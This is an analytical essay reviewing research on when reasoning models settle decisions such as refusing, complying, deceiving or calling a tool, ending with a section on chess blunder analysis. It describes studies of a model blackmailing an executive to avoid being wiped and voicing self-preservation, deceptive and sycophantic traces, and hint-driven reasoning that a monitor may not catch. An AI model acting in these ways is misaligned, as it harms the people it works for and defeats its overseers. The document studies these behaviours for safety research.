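An average of 0.2 could still include many undecided cases. If a fifth of the prefixes led to refusal exactly half the time and each of the others always led to the same outcome, the average would be $0.2 \times 0.875 = 0.175$.

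The fair coin is also a poor comparison for a model that nearly always does the same thing. Qwen3-8B refused about 13% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones, or 9% overall. Even if every prompt had the same 9% chance of refusal and the thinking had no effect, the model's continuation variance would be only about 0.3. For GPT-OSS-20B, which refused 58% overall, the same calculation gives about 0.85, so a value below 0.2 is much stronger evidence.

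In a related experiment with the same cuts, Ri and colleagues made the model answer immediately after the cut. If they did the same here, $q$ leaves out any change in the model's decision that would have come in the remaining 80% of the thinking.

Ri and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome was the same in both settings for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With thinking on, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

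### Apparent changes of mind

Thinking traces often read as though the model were weighing the request. Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three other language models label every sentence as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance. Between 15 and 34% of traces switched from one leaning to the other at least once. For each switch, they cut the trace once before the switch and once after it, then sampled 100 final responses from each cut.

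About 74% of the switches came when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the responses from before the switch had the same outcome. Depending on the model, 71 to 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always moved it in the direction the text suggested.

This is good evidence that a sentence like "but this could be dangerous" is a poor guide to whether the model is undecided. It is weaker evidence that nothing in the trace matters, because the test looked only at changes of stance. A sentence that the labellers marked as neutral could shift the outcome without being counted, much as "Mia" did in the trace about the actress. Switches with a significant effect were also not negligible, at one for every five to eleven traces.

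A few inserted words can also override the disposition. When Ri and colleagues started Olmo-3-7B-Think's thinking with "Let's think about safety first", its rate of harmful compliance fell from 71% to 31%, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 21% to 49%. The prompts were the same in both cases, though the model might rarely have written those words on its own.

### Steering a decision before the thinking starts

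A signal that a probe can read might still have no influence on what the model does. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a different decision, whether a model calls a software tool or answers without one. In two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe predicted the decision from the hidden state just before the first thinking token, with an AUROC above 0.90 on two benchmarks.

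Esakkiraja and colleagues then took the average difference between the hidden states that preceded tool calls and those that did not, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's hidden states. At the strongest setting with thinking on, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A similar vector derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

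In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play music. When it is pushed towards tool use, its reasoning leads it to set the volume to 100.

So the signal is related to something that affects behaviour. But Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push throughout the prompt and the generated text, including where the model made its final choice, so the experiment doesn't establish that the state before the thinking caused the decision by itself. Applying the push only to the prompt would test that.

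### One choice token, two explanations

In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment on goal–harm conflicts, a one-token answer almost completely determined the action, which seems at first to support only the single-token view. After that answer, the conflict hardly mattered. Two fixed rates, about 98% after a harmful answer and 3% after a refusal, predicted the action almost as well as rates that varied with the goal, the harm and the model's initial preference.

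The token's own probability came from the prompt, however, and Jaipersaud and Creager could predict much of it. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make the 252 conflicts. In separate questions, they asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harmful acts would be worse to perform. From these answers they gave every goal an importance score $G$ and every harm a severity score $S$, and then fitted

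$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G - \beta_S S$$

where $w$ is the probability of the harmful answer. The formula explained 56% of the variation in these log-odds between conflicts that they had left out of the fit. It did about as well when they left out every conflict involving a particular goal or harm. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. A version with a separately fitted effect for each goal and each harm reached 81%, so much of what the scores missed also came from the content of the prompt.

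This result fits both views because they explain different parts of it. The prompt sets the odds of the answer token, and the token then determines the action. The token explains why the model acted harmfully on one run and refused on the next with the same prompt, while the goal and the harm explain why it is harmful in one conflict and harmless in another.

In this set of conflicts, differences between prompts explained more of the variation in the model's choices than token sampling did. The model's choice was close to certain in 197 of the 252 conflicts. If it never varied in those and was random in the other 55, differences between conflicts would account for about 76% of the variance and sampling for 24%. Even that may overstate the role of sampling, because each conflict's probability is an average over ten versions of the prompt. In a conflict near 50%, the model's choice could be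 certain for each version but change with the wording.

The disposition also depends heavily on how the conflict is presented and what form of response is requested. Jaipersaud and Creager rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios, which moved the log-odds towards refusal. By their fitted line, a 99% chance of the harmful answer would typically fall to about 8%. Asking for a tool call instead of a sentence describing the next step raised the rate of harmful action from 48% to 74%.

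When the model instead had to find the facts by searching a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in only 3% of runs, and in 84% it neither took that action nor refused. The prompt in that setting doesn't contain the conflict, so the model can't have resolved it before writing its first token. An explanation of how agents behave therefore has to include what they find after the prompt.

### Predicting across prompts and within one prompt

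The main objection to the view that the decision comes before the visible text is that a probe can predict outcomes very well across prompts, yet be useless for predicting the response to a prompt whose harm probability is 0.5. For example, two hypothetical sets of 100 prompts could both have an average harm rate of 50%. In set A, the model always answers 50 of the prompts harmfully and always answers the other 50 safely. In set B, it answers each prompt harmfully half the time.

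| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC of a probe that reads $H_0$ perfectly | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Variance between prompts | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average variance within a prompt | 0 | 0.25 |

The last two rows are the two parts of the total variance in outcomes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome}) = \mathrm{Var}(H_0) + \mathbb{E}[H_0(1-H_0)]$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way, into data variance and prediction variance. Tokens can account only for the prediction variance. In set A, every outcome is decided before the visible text begins, whereas in set B something in the text must decide every outcome.

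Real sets of prompts mix those whose outcome is settled in advance with those that could go either way. Suppose 40 prompts always lead to harm, 40 never do, and 20 are open, leading to harm half the time. A probe that read $H_0$ perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.98, higher than any that Ri and colleagues report, but it could only guess on the 20 open prompts. The AUROC stays high because only 4% of the comparisons between a harmful and a safe reply involve two open prompts, and the probe gets half of those right by chance.

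Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the objection into a formula. An AUROC compares pairs of runs with different outcomes. If $\lambda$ is the share of these pairs in which both runs come from the same prompt, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Ri and colleagues used one reply per prompt for their probe, so $\lambda$ is 0 and the within-prompt part doesn't affect the result. More replies wouldn't have helped much at the first token. If two runs on the same prompt both begin with "Okay", they have the same hidden state at that token and get the same score, even if one later refuses and the other complies.

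Bulut tested whether a probe can predict which runs will succeed a few tokens later, once they have begun to differ. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. At the fourth token, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare, it scored 0.496, which is no better than guessing. Its within-problem score was no better at any of the ten positions tested, up to token 512.

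Even across problems, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.55 by token 32. Bulut describes the early signal as an echo of the prompt that fades as the model writes. This fading may also explain part of the valley that Ri and colleagues found.

A predictor can reach such scores without examining the model's state or even its text. For 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted whether each succeeded from the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.873. A similar test for refusal would be easy to run, using the refusal rate in other replies to the same prompt.

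Some information distinguishes successful from failed attempts at the same prompt, but the signal found so far is weak at the start of the output. Bulut trained a probe specifically to make this distinction, and its AUROC was 0.49 at token 4 and 0.56 at token 32. Three problems were exceptions, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had skipped the reasoning.

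In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in how confident five models were in their next tokens. Confidence early in a response helped to show which questions a model would tend to get right. Confidence also helped, though less, to show which of several answers to the same question was right, but mostly near the end of the response.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger signal when comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A probe on hidden states from before the answer appeared distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.74, although with only 73 pairs the 95% interval is 0.64 to 0.83. The model had already written some text by then, so this result doesn't support the claim that the decision comes before the text.

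All of this within-prompt evidence concerns right and wrong answers. Refusal could behave differently, but the logic of the objection is the same.

### How many prompts are open

The view that the decision comes before the text would still be mostly right if open prompts, whose outcomes vary between tries, were rare. In Larsen's experiment at temperature 1, between 13 and 24% of the harmful prompts received more than one label in five tries, depending on the model. That is a minority, but five tries miss even more open prompts than twenty do. Simple features of the wording, such as sentence count and words like "bomb", predicted fairly well which prompts would be unstable, so the prompt also influences how much the outcome varies.

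Deception seems to be less settled in advance. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) describes sampling five reasoning traces for each moral dilemma in a set. A large proportion of deceptive recommendations became honest on another try, while honest ones rarely became deceptive. The paper takes this as a sign that deception is fragile, but this difference must appear whenever honesty is the more common outcome. Two random tries at the same dilemma are as likely to go from honest to deceptive as the reverse, so the switches make up a larger share of the rarer deceptive answers. The result does show that many deceptive answers came from prompts that often lead to honest ones, so those prompts hadn't determined whether the answer would be deceptive.

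A harm probability near zero also doesn't explain the rare harmful replies that Angell and colleagues found by heavy sampling. If a model answers a query harmfully once in 1,000 runs, its disposition explains the 999 refusals, but something in the sampling has to explain the harmful reply, which may be the one that matters for safety.

### What can happen in the first fifth of a trace

On an open prompt, a low continuation variance would be evidence against the before-the-text view. By the identity for squared swings, the share of the total that has been decided by a given point is

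$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[H_t(1-H_t)]}{H_0(1-H_0)}$$

If a prompt has $H_0 = 0.5$ and the true continuation variance is 0.2 after a fifth of the thinking, the numerator is $0.2/4 = 0.05$ and the denominator is 0.25, so the text already written has decided 80% of the total. For a prompt with $H_0 = 0.05$, the continuation variance is 0.19 before the model writes anything, so the same value after a fifth of the thinking would mean that the text has decided nothing. An average over many prompts can't distinguish these cases without the starting value.

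A fifth of a thinking trace is also a lot of text. Ri and colleagues let their models think for up to 16,384 tokens, and even in a trace of 2,000 tokens, the first fifth has 400. Those 400 tokens could contain one pivotal token, an opening sentence that settles the outcome, or a gradual drift over 20 sentences. Telling these apart requires resampling at many points within the same prompt, as Merrill and Srivastava did for deception.

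The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Ri and colleagues found that refusals and compliances were already well separated at the first token in the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and that continuation variance in GPT-OSS-20B was low when averaged over many prompts. But on the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, the outcome in both models still depended on which trace the model wrote.

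## The case that the decision is spread over plans and sentences

Ideas in a thinking trace can be hard to remove. If a researcher cuts a trace just before a sentence that proposes a plan, then lets the model continue, the same plan may reappear a few sentences later. Models also correct their own mistakes, as Qwen3-4B did after two cliffs. An outcome that survives such changes can't depend much on the exact token at one position, so some researchers ask which sentences and ideas it depends on.

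### How to measure the importance of a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence $S$ and sample 100 continuations, each of which starts with a new sentence $T$. They also sample 100 continuations from just after $S$ and compare the final answers. Often $T$ means much the same as $S$, and then the comparison reveals little about what $S$ did. They therefore keep only the continuations in which $T$ has a different meaning:

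$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the final answer when $S$ stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when $T$ replaces $S$. To compare meanings, a small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median similarity across all pairs of original and replacement sentences in the data.

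Suppose a problem has one right and one wrong answer, and the model is right 80% of the time after $S$ and 30% of the time after a sentence with a different meaning. The importance of $S$ is then about 0.58. If the two rates were 52% and 50%, it would be 0.0008. The measure grows roughly with the square of the difference between the rates, so small differences give values close to zero.

Because of the filter, importance also differs from a swing. Let $q$ be the probability that the model writes a sentence with the same meaning as $S$, let $s$ be the success probability after such a sentence, and let $a$ be the average success probability after all other sentences. As with single tokens, the swing is $(1-q)(s-a)$.

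Bogdan and colleagues' formula compares $s$ with $a$ but omits the factor $1-q$. A line of arithmetic that the model would write 99 times out of 100 can therefore score as very important even though it decides almost nothing. Because the cut-off is the median, half of all replacements count as different. With $q = 0.5$, the sentence in the example has a swing of 25 percentage points, half the 50-point gap between $s$ and $a$.

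Sentences are also more practical to analyze than tokens. In a blog post about this work, Bogdan and Macar point out that a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and that one sentence often makes a single claim. This lets them sort sentences by function, which would make little sense for a token like "the".

### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues used ten problems from the MATH benchmark that a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters solved 25 to 75% of the time, so the outcome was open at the start. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations at every sentence takes roughly 288,000 in total, and doing so at every token would have taken 29 times as many. They excluded sentences written after more than 98% of continuations agreed on the answer.

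GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Calculations were the most common, at 33%. On average, sentences that calculate or recall a fact were less important than sentences that propose a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack. Bogdan and colleagues call the most influential sentences "thought anchors".

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The chance of a correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal and working out the bits from there, and the chance rises sharply. The conversion, the answer of 19 and the discovery of the mistake all follow from that plan.

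Bogdan and colleagues also tried interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer at once. By that measure, calculations had the largest effect and the role of sentence 13 disappeared. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) explains the difference formally by distinguishing the "commitment", which is the chance that an answer demanded now is correct, from the "verdict", which is the chance that the final answer will be correct. The verdict is the success probability. Carrying out a good plan raises the commitment, even if the plan had already made the verdict high.

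*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses forced answers to track which action an agent prefers. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled. The chance of a change by the next checkpoint fell from 13% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 2% in the last. The preference therefore seems to settle gradually, whereas Scalena and colleagues often saw the favoured answer become stable in a single step. We can't tell from either result how quickly the probability of the final outcome moved.

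Plans probably do matter more than calculations, at least for these problems. Calculations were less often replaced by something with a different meaning, so their scores rest on fewer continuations. Random error tends to raise a KL divergence, so the smaller sample would inflate the scores of calculations. Leaving out the factor $1-q$ also favours calculations, yet plans and doubts still scored higher.

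A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but it was tested on the same ten problems and distilled from the same teacher, R1. Attention in the larger model provides some further evidence, as certain heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Resampling the sentences these heads focus on tends to have a larger effect on later sentences, but the correlation is only 0.22.

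*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that resampling takes a lot of compute and is not very local, since all the text after the resampling point changes. The compute required is a real problem. But to learn what decided an outcome, we should count the effects a sentence has through the text that follows it, and resampling includes those effects.

### Which sentences lead to blackmail

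Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied the method to a harmful act. They adapted a scenario from researchers at Anthropic in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe Alex and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

The experiment used four reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They are much larger than most models in this literature. For each model, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the replies into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

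With the formula from *Thought Anchors*, every type of sentence had about the same importance. Macar and colleagues suspected that this was because removed ideas came back. They measured this with a score called resilience:

1. Resample the trace from the sentence in question.
2. Look through the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, go to that sentence and resample from there.
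4. Count the rounds until no close match appears.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. They had the lowest resilience of any type in all four models. (Resilience probably depends on position as well, since an early sentence leaves more text in which a match could turn up.)

Macar and colleagues then defined a stricter measure, which requires the idea to stay out of the whole remaining trace:

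$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the sentence at position $i$, and $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of the new continuation. Self-preservation statements scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points when two outcomes are near 50%. Planning sentences, such as one that proposes emailing Kyle to make clear that the affair will come out, scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision comes from recognising leverage and forming a plan, and that the talk of survival is mostly rationalisation.

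The result for planning is weaker than it looks, because a trace that never contains a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail. Suppose a model blackmails Kyle in 60% of continuations whether or not it writes a planning sentence now, because it usually thinks of the plan later, so the swing at that sentence is zero. If the rate is 5% in continuations where the plan never appears, the stricter measure compares 60% with 5%, and the sentence gets a high score. The measure can therefore show that blackmail requires a plan, but not which sentence made blackmail likely. The original formula doesn't have this flaw, and planning sentences had no clear advantage under it.

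The same flaw should raise the score of self-preservation statements if they tend to accompany blackmail, so their low score is more convincing. Macar and colleagues also inserted such statements at various points in the traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. However, two sets of 100 rollouts with the same true rate would typically give a KL divergence of about 0.01 by chance. Scores well below that suggest the outcome barely varied at many of these sentences, perhaps because the model was already almost certain to blackmail Kyle. A wish to survive could also influence the model without appearing in the trace. Macar and colleagues accept that their null result isn't definitive because they examined only the text.

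A direct test of the view that the decision is spread out would require the share of $H_0(1-H_0)$ that fell on planning sentences. We can't calculate that share because all the base traces ended in blackmail and the importance scores don't measure how likely blackmail was at the start ($H_0$).

### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

Many earlier experiments tested the role of reasoning by editing it by hand. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the new text at that point. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many next sentences from the model and keep those with the meaning they want.

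Researchers compared the effects of inserting on-policy and off-policy sentences into the model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested an alternative, or otherwise gave the model a reason to reconsider. The model generated the on-policy sentences in the same context. The off-policy sentences were written by the researchers or taken from other models' traces or the same model's traces in other contexts. Most off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The results were similar whether the sentences were inserted at random positions or at the five most important sentences of each trace.

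The table shows how often the model ignored an insertion in the text that immediately followed, and how often it changed its plan. It includes a third test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
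| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Sampled on-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

Macar and colleagues inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" into one trace, just after the model had written that only Kyle could start the wipe. The model kept writing about Kyle's keycard and didn't respond to the inserted doubt. In their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, they suggest that text the model didn't write triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. A forced edit can therefore understate how much an idea matters. For example, inserting a clumsy sentence about ethics may change nothing even if ethical reasoning does influence the model.

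A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that a sentence written for a particular point in the trace is likely to be more relevant than a stock phrase, and so may carry more information. The table also gives only mixed support to the claim about foreign text. In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones. In mathematics, the model ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Some forced text also clearly works, such as the word "Safety" at the start of a thinking trace.

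Forced edits can also overstate how much ordinary sampling affects the outcome if the model would rarely write the inserted sentence on its own. On-policy sampling avoids unnatural text, but researchers still have to measure how often the model produces the sentence.

### The gradual influence of a hint

The best evidence for a diffuse influence comes from another experiment in *Thought Branches*. Macar and colleagues gave the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often, based on 100 attempts with the hint and 100 without.

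For each question, the researchers picked a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of that trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. If one sentence carried the influence of the hint, the rate of the hinted answer should jump when that sentence is added.

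Usually the rate rose gradually, without a spike at any one sentence. A slight bias seemed to run through the whole reasoning, affecting which facts the model recalled, how it presented them and whether it reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this pattern "nudged reasoning" and argue that a monitor looking for a single lie in such a trace may find none.

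This shows that a steady bias can build up over many sentences. The sentences came from a model that had seen the hint, while the continuations came from one that hadn't, so each sentence could push the probability a little in the same direction. In ordinary sampling, however, a model continues its own text under the same prompt. Upward and downward changes in the probability must then cancel on average, so a long run of small steps in one direction should be uncommon.

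If the decision were spread evenly over an ordinary trace, the probability would rise and fall in small steps. With $H_0 = 0.5$ and 144 sentences, the typical change per sentence would be $\sqrt{0.25/144}$, or about 4 percentage points. An estimate from 100 rollouts has a standard error of about 5 points when the probability is near 0.5, so such a trace would be hard to distinguish from one in which most sentences don't change the probability.

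The choice of traces also matters, because Macar and colleagues selected them by hand and every one ended in the hinted answer. They describe the rise as usually gradual but don't count the exceptions. Averaging over 40 questions would smooth out jumps that occur at different points, although the ten individual traces they plot are meant to show the same gradual pattern.

Their experiment on job applications is closer to ordinary sampling. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job on eight prompts, and said yes 46% of the time on average. Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé, sampled one continuation from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. One continuation gives a poor estimate for a single sentence, but averaging over a group gives a good estimate for that group.

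The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" had the largest average effect, raising the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. Mentioning that one candidate was bilingual lowered the chance by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, because the outcome was already settled when the model wrote it. These small numbers fit the view that the decision is spread out, but an average can hide larger effects in individual traces. A sentence that raises the chance by 30 points in one trace and lowers it by 30 in another has an average effect of zero.

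### When one sentence has a large effect

Other experiments find much sharper changes. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied whether reasoning models agree with a user's wrong answer to a science question. The user describes personal worries or doubts over several turns, then suggests the wrong answer. In one example, the user's grandmother lost her village to a tsunami, and the model cites this as a reason to accept a wrong answer about tidal waves.

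Duszenko used 20 rollouts per sentence to look for sentences that changed the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. For a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement with the user contained such a sentence, compared with 13% of the traces that ended correctly. The sentences that led to agreement were most common 5 to 15% of the way through the trace.

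Different set-ups may explain why this result appears to contradict the hint experiment, which also concerns a suggested wrong answer. Duszenko's users apply emotional pressure that the model often discusses openly, while Macar and colleagues chose traces that never mentioned the hint. An influence may well be easier to trace to a particular sentence when the model mentions it.

Duszenko's counts are also hard to believe. They include 1,462 sentences that lowered the probability of a correct answer by at least 50 points, but only 101 traces that ended in agreement with the user. If all of these sentences are in those traces, each trace has more than 14 on average. After a fall of 50 points, the probability has to recover before it can fall that far again, yet only 360 sentences in the whole dataset raised it by as much. With 20 rollouts, random variation typically produces differences of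 16 points or less, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the counts. Unless something else does, the 87% figure is not strong evidence.

Merrill and Srivastava provide better evidence for abrupt changes. They studied traces in which deception would benefit the model. Some deceptive traces contained a sentence that raised the chance of deception by more than 0.3. In those traces, the first such sentence came 57 to 67% of the way through on average, depending on the model, so these decisions often fell well after the opening.

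Human readers could often recognise these sentences. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers 100 excerpts that stopped just before such a sentence, and versions that included it. The share that most workers judged to be heading for deception rose from 26% to 79% when the sentence was included. This is compatible with the finding by Ri and colleagues that most apparent changes of mind have no effect on whether a model refuses, since most sentences that sound like decisions could have no effect even if most sentences with a large effect sound like decisions. Ri and colleagues chose sentences that sounded decisive and measured their effect, whereas Merrill and Srivastava tested how readers interpreted sentences already known to have a large effect.

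How often such jumps occur depends on the outcome as well as the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, only 16% of deceptive traces had a large jump towards deception, but 71% of honest traces had a large jump towards honesty. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 58% for deceptive traces and 21% for honest ones. Different starting probabilities could produce this pattern. If the probability of deception starts at 0.8, it can't rise by 0.3 unless it falls first, whereas in an honest trace it has to fall by 0.8. The 16% figure for GPT-OSS-20B therefore doesn't show that its decisions were gradual.

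### One token inside a sentence

A jump at a sentence doesn't show whether the whole sentence or just one of its tokens is pivotal. Sentences in *Thought Anchors* average about 29 tokens, and the first word may commit the model to the rest. In sentence 13 of the base-16 problem, "Alternatively" may have raised the chance of success before the model wrote what the alternative was. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge this limit, so their experiments on the model's internal activity change the whole sentence. Resampling only between sentences can also miss pivotal tokens whose effects cancel within a sentence, and pivotal token search can miss tokens in the same way.

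The blog post *Token level forking paths in reasoning traces* examines three traces by a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, resampling 20 times at every token. In an anatomy question, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 30% to 80% as the model wrote the phrase "anterior and lateral to this muscle". The model had given "anterior" a probability of 14%. If that word accounts for the whole rise, the alternatives must have led to a correct answer about 22% of the time, since $0.14 \times 0.80 + 0.86 \times 0.22 \approx 0.30$.

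In another trace, the chance changed little during the earlier reasoning, then rose from about 30% to between 80 and 100% when the model named "Option H". The author chose these traces because they looked interesting and warns that the results are not rigorous. Still, they show that a few words can account for most of a sentence's effect on the outcome, even in a model that writes long thinking traces.

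For blackmail and deception, an experiment could resample after each token in the sentences that already show a large jump. A 14-word sentence has about 19 tokens, so 64 continuations after each token would total roughly 1,200. Testing 100 such sentences would take about 120,000 continuations, far fewer than the 94 million that Merrill and Srivastava sampled to find them. If one token usually accounted for most of the jump, the sentence would just be a convenient place to look for that token. If the change built up over the sentence, the single-token view would be wrong even where the decision looks abrupt.

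## How chess and Go engines find the decisive moves

People who study chess and Go have long asked when a result was decided, and they have far more data. One chess website alone has over a billion recorded games. Engines, programs that play much better than any human, can score the position after every move.

### From a position to a chance of winning

A chess engine scores a position by searching ahead through the available moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of the search, then works backwards, choosing the best move for the side to play at each step.

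Suppose a player has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between replies that leave the player with a score of +300 or −100. After the second, the choice is between +50 and +20. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the player, so the first move is worth −100 and the second is worth +20. The player will pick the second move, so the position is worth +20.

These scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. The pawn is the weakest piece. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, gives White a lead of about 20 centipawns at the start of the game because White moves first.

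An engine scores a position on the assumption that the player will find the best move, so a move can preserve the score or lower it but can't raise it. The chess website Lichess says in its guide to computer analysis that good moves don't exist for an engine. A token, by contrast, can raise or lower the probability of harm.

A loss of 300 centipawns is a disaster in an even game but hardly matters in one that is already won. Lichess therefore converts the score $c$ into a percentage chance of winning:

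$$W = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right)$$

At $c = 0$ this gives a 50% chance, and losing 300 centipawns lowers it to 24.9%. For a player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead, the same loss only lowers the chance from 97.5% to 92.9%.

Lichess fitted this curve to games between players rated about 2300, who are very strong but well below the world's best. Other players would need a different curve. Lichess's curve gives a one-pawn lead a 59% chance. Stockfish's documentation gives the same lead about a 50% chance of a win and nearly 50% of a draw, according to a question on the Lichess forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* If a draw counts as half a win, that comes to about 75%. Lichess and Stockfish's documentation may also define a centipawn differently.

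### Exact results and the definition of a blunder

For positions with few pieces, computers can replace the estimate with the exact result. They start from finished positions, such as checkmates, and work backwards through every position that could lead to them, recording whether each is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. The resulting table, called a tablebase, takes up more than 100 terabytes for positions with up to seven pieces.

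A blunder is a move that is much worse than the best one available. With a tablebase, this means any move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. With an engine, someone has to choose how large a drop in evaluation counts. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) counts any move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Under the Lichess formula for converting centipawns to winning chances, a 10-point drop corresponds to a loss of about 110 centipawns in an even position, but about 470 for a player who is already 1,000 ahead.

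The two definitions can disagree. An engine may score one move well above another when both lead to the same result, and an engine-based rule could then label the lower-scored move a blunder. The tablebase definition can instead miss a mistake. If two moves both keep the draw but one is much harder for the opponent to answer, choosing the other gives up a real chance of winning, but that definition doesn't count it as an error.

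### Difficulty, skill and time

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase to study when people blunder. It covered 24.6 million positions from online amateur games and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players. All had six pieces or fewer, and the study excluded positions where the player to move was already losing, because no move could make the result worse.

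In each position they counted the legal moves, $n$, and how many of them were blunders, $b$. The ratio $\beta = b/n$ is the blunder potential, the chance that a player who moved at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model fitted the blunder rate quite well, in which a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder:

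$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

The best fit was $c \approx 15$ for the amateurs and $c \approx 100$ for the top players. When half the available moves are blunders, the model predicts that amateurs blunder 6% of the time and top players 1%. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

How often players blundered depended more on the position than on their skill. An 1800-rated amateur almost always beats a 1200-rated one, but 1800-rated amateurs blundered more often than 1200-rated ones when the share of possible moves that were blunders was 20 percentage points higher. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the moves were blunders than 1200-rated amateurs did when only 30% were.

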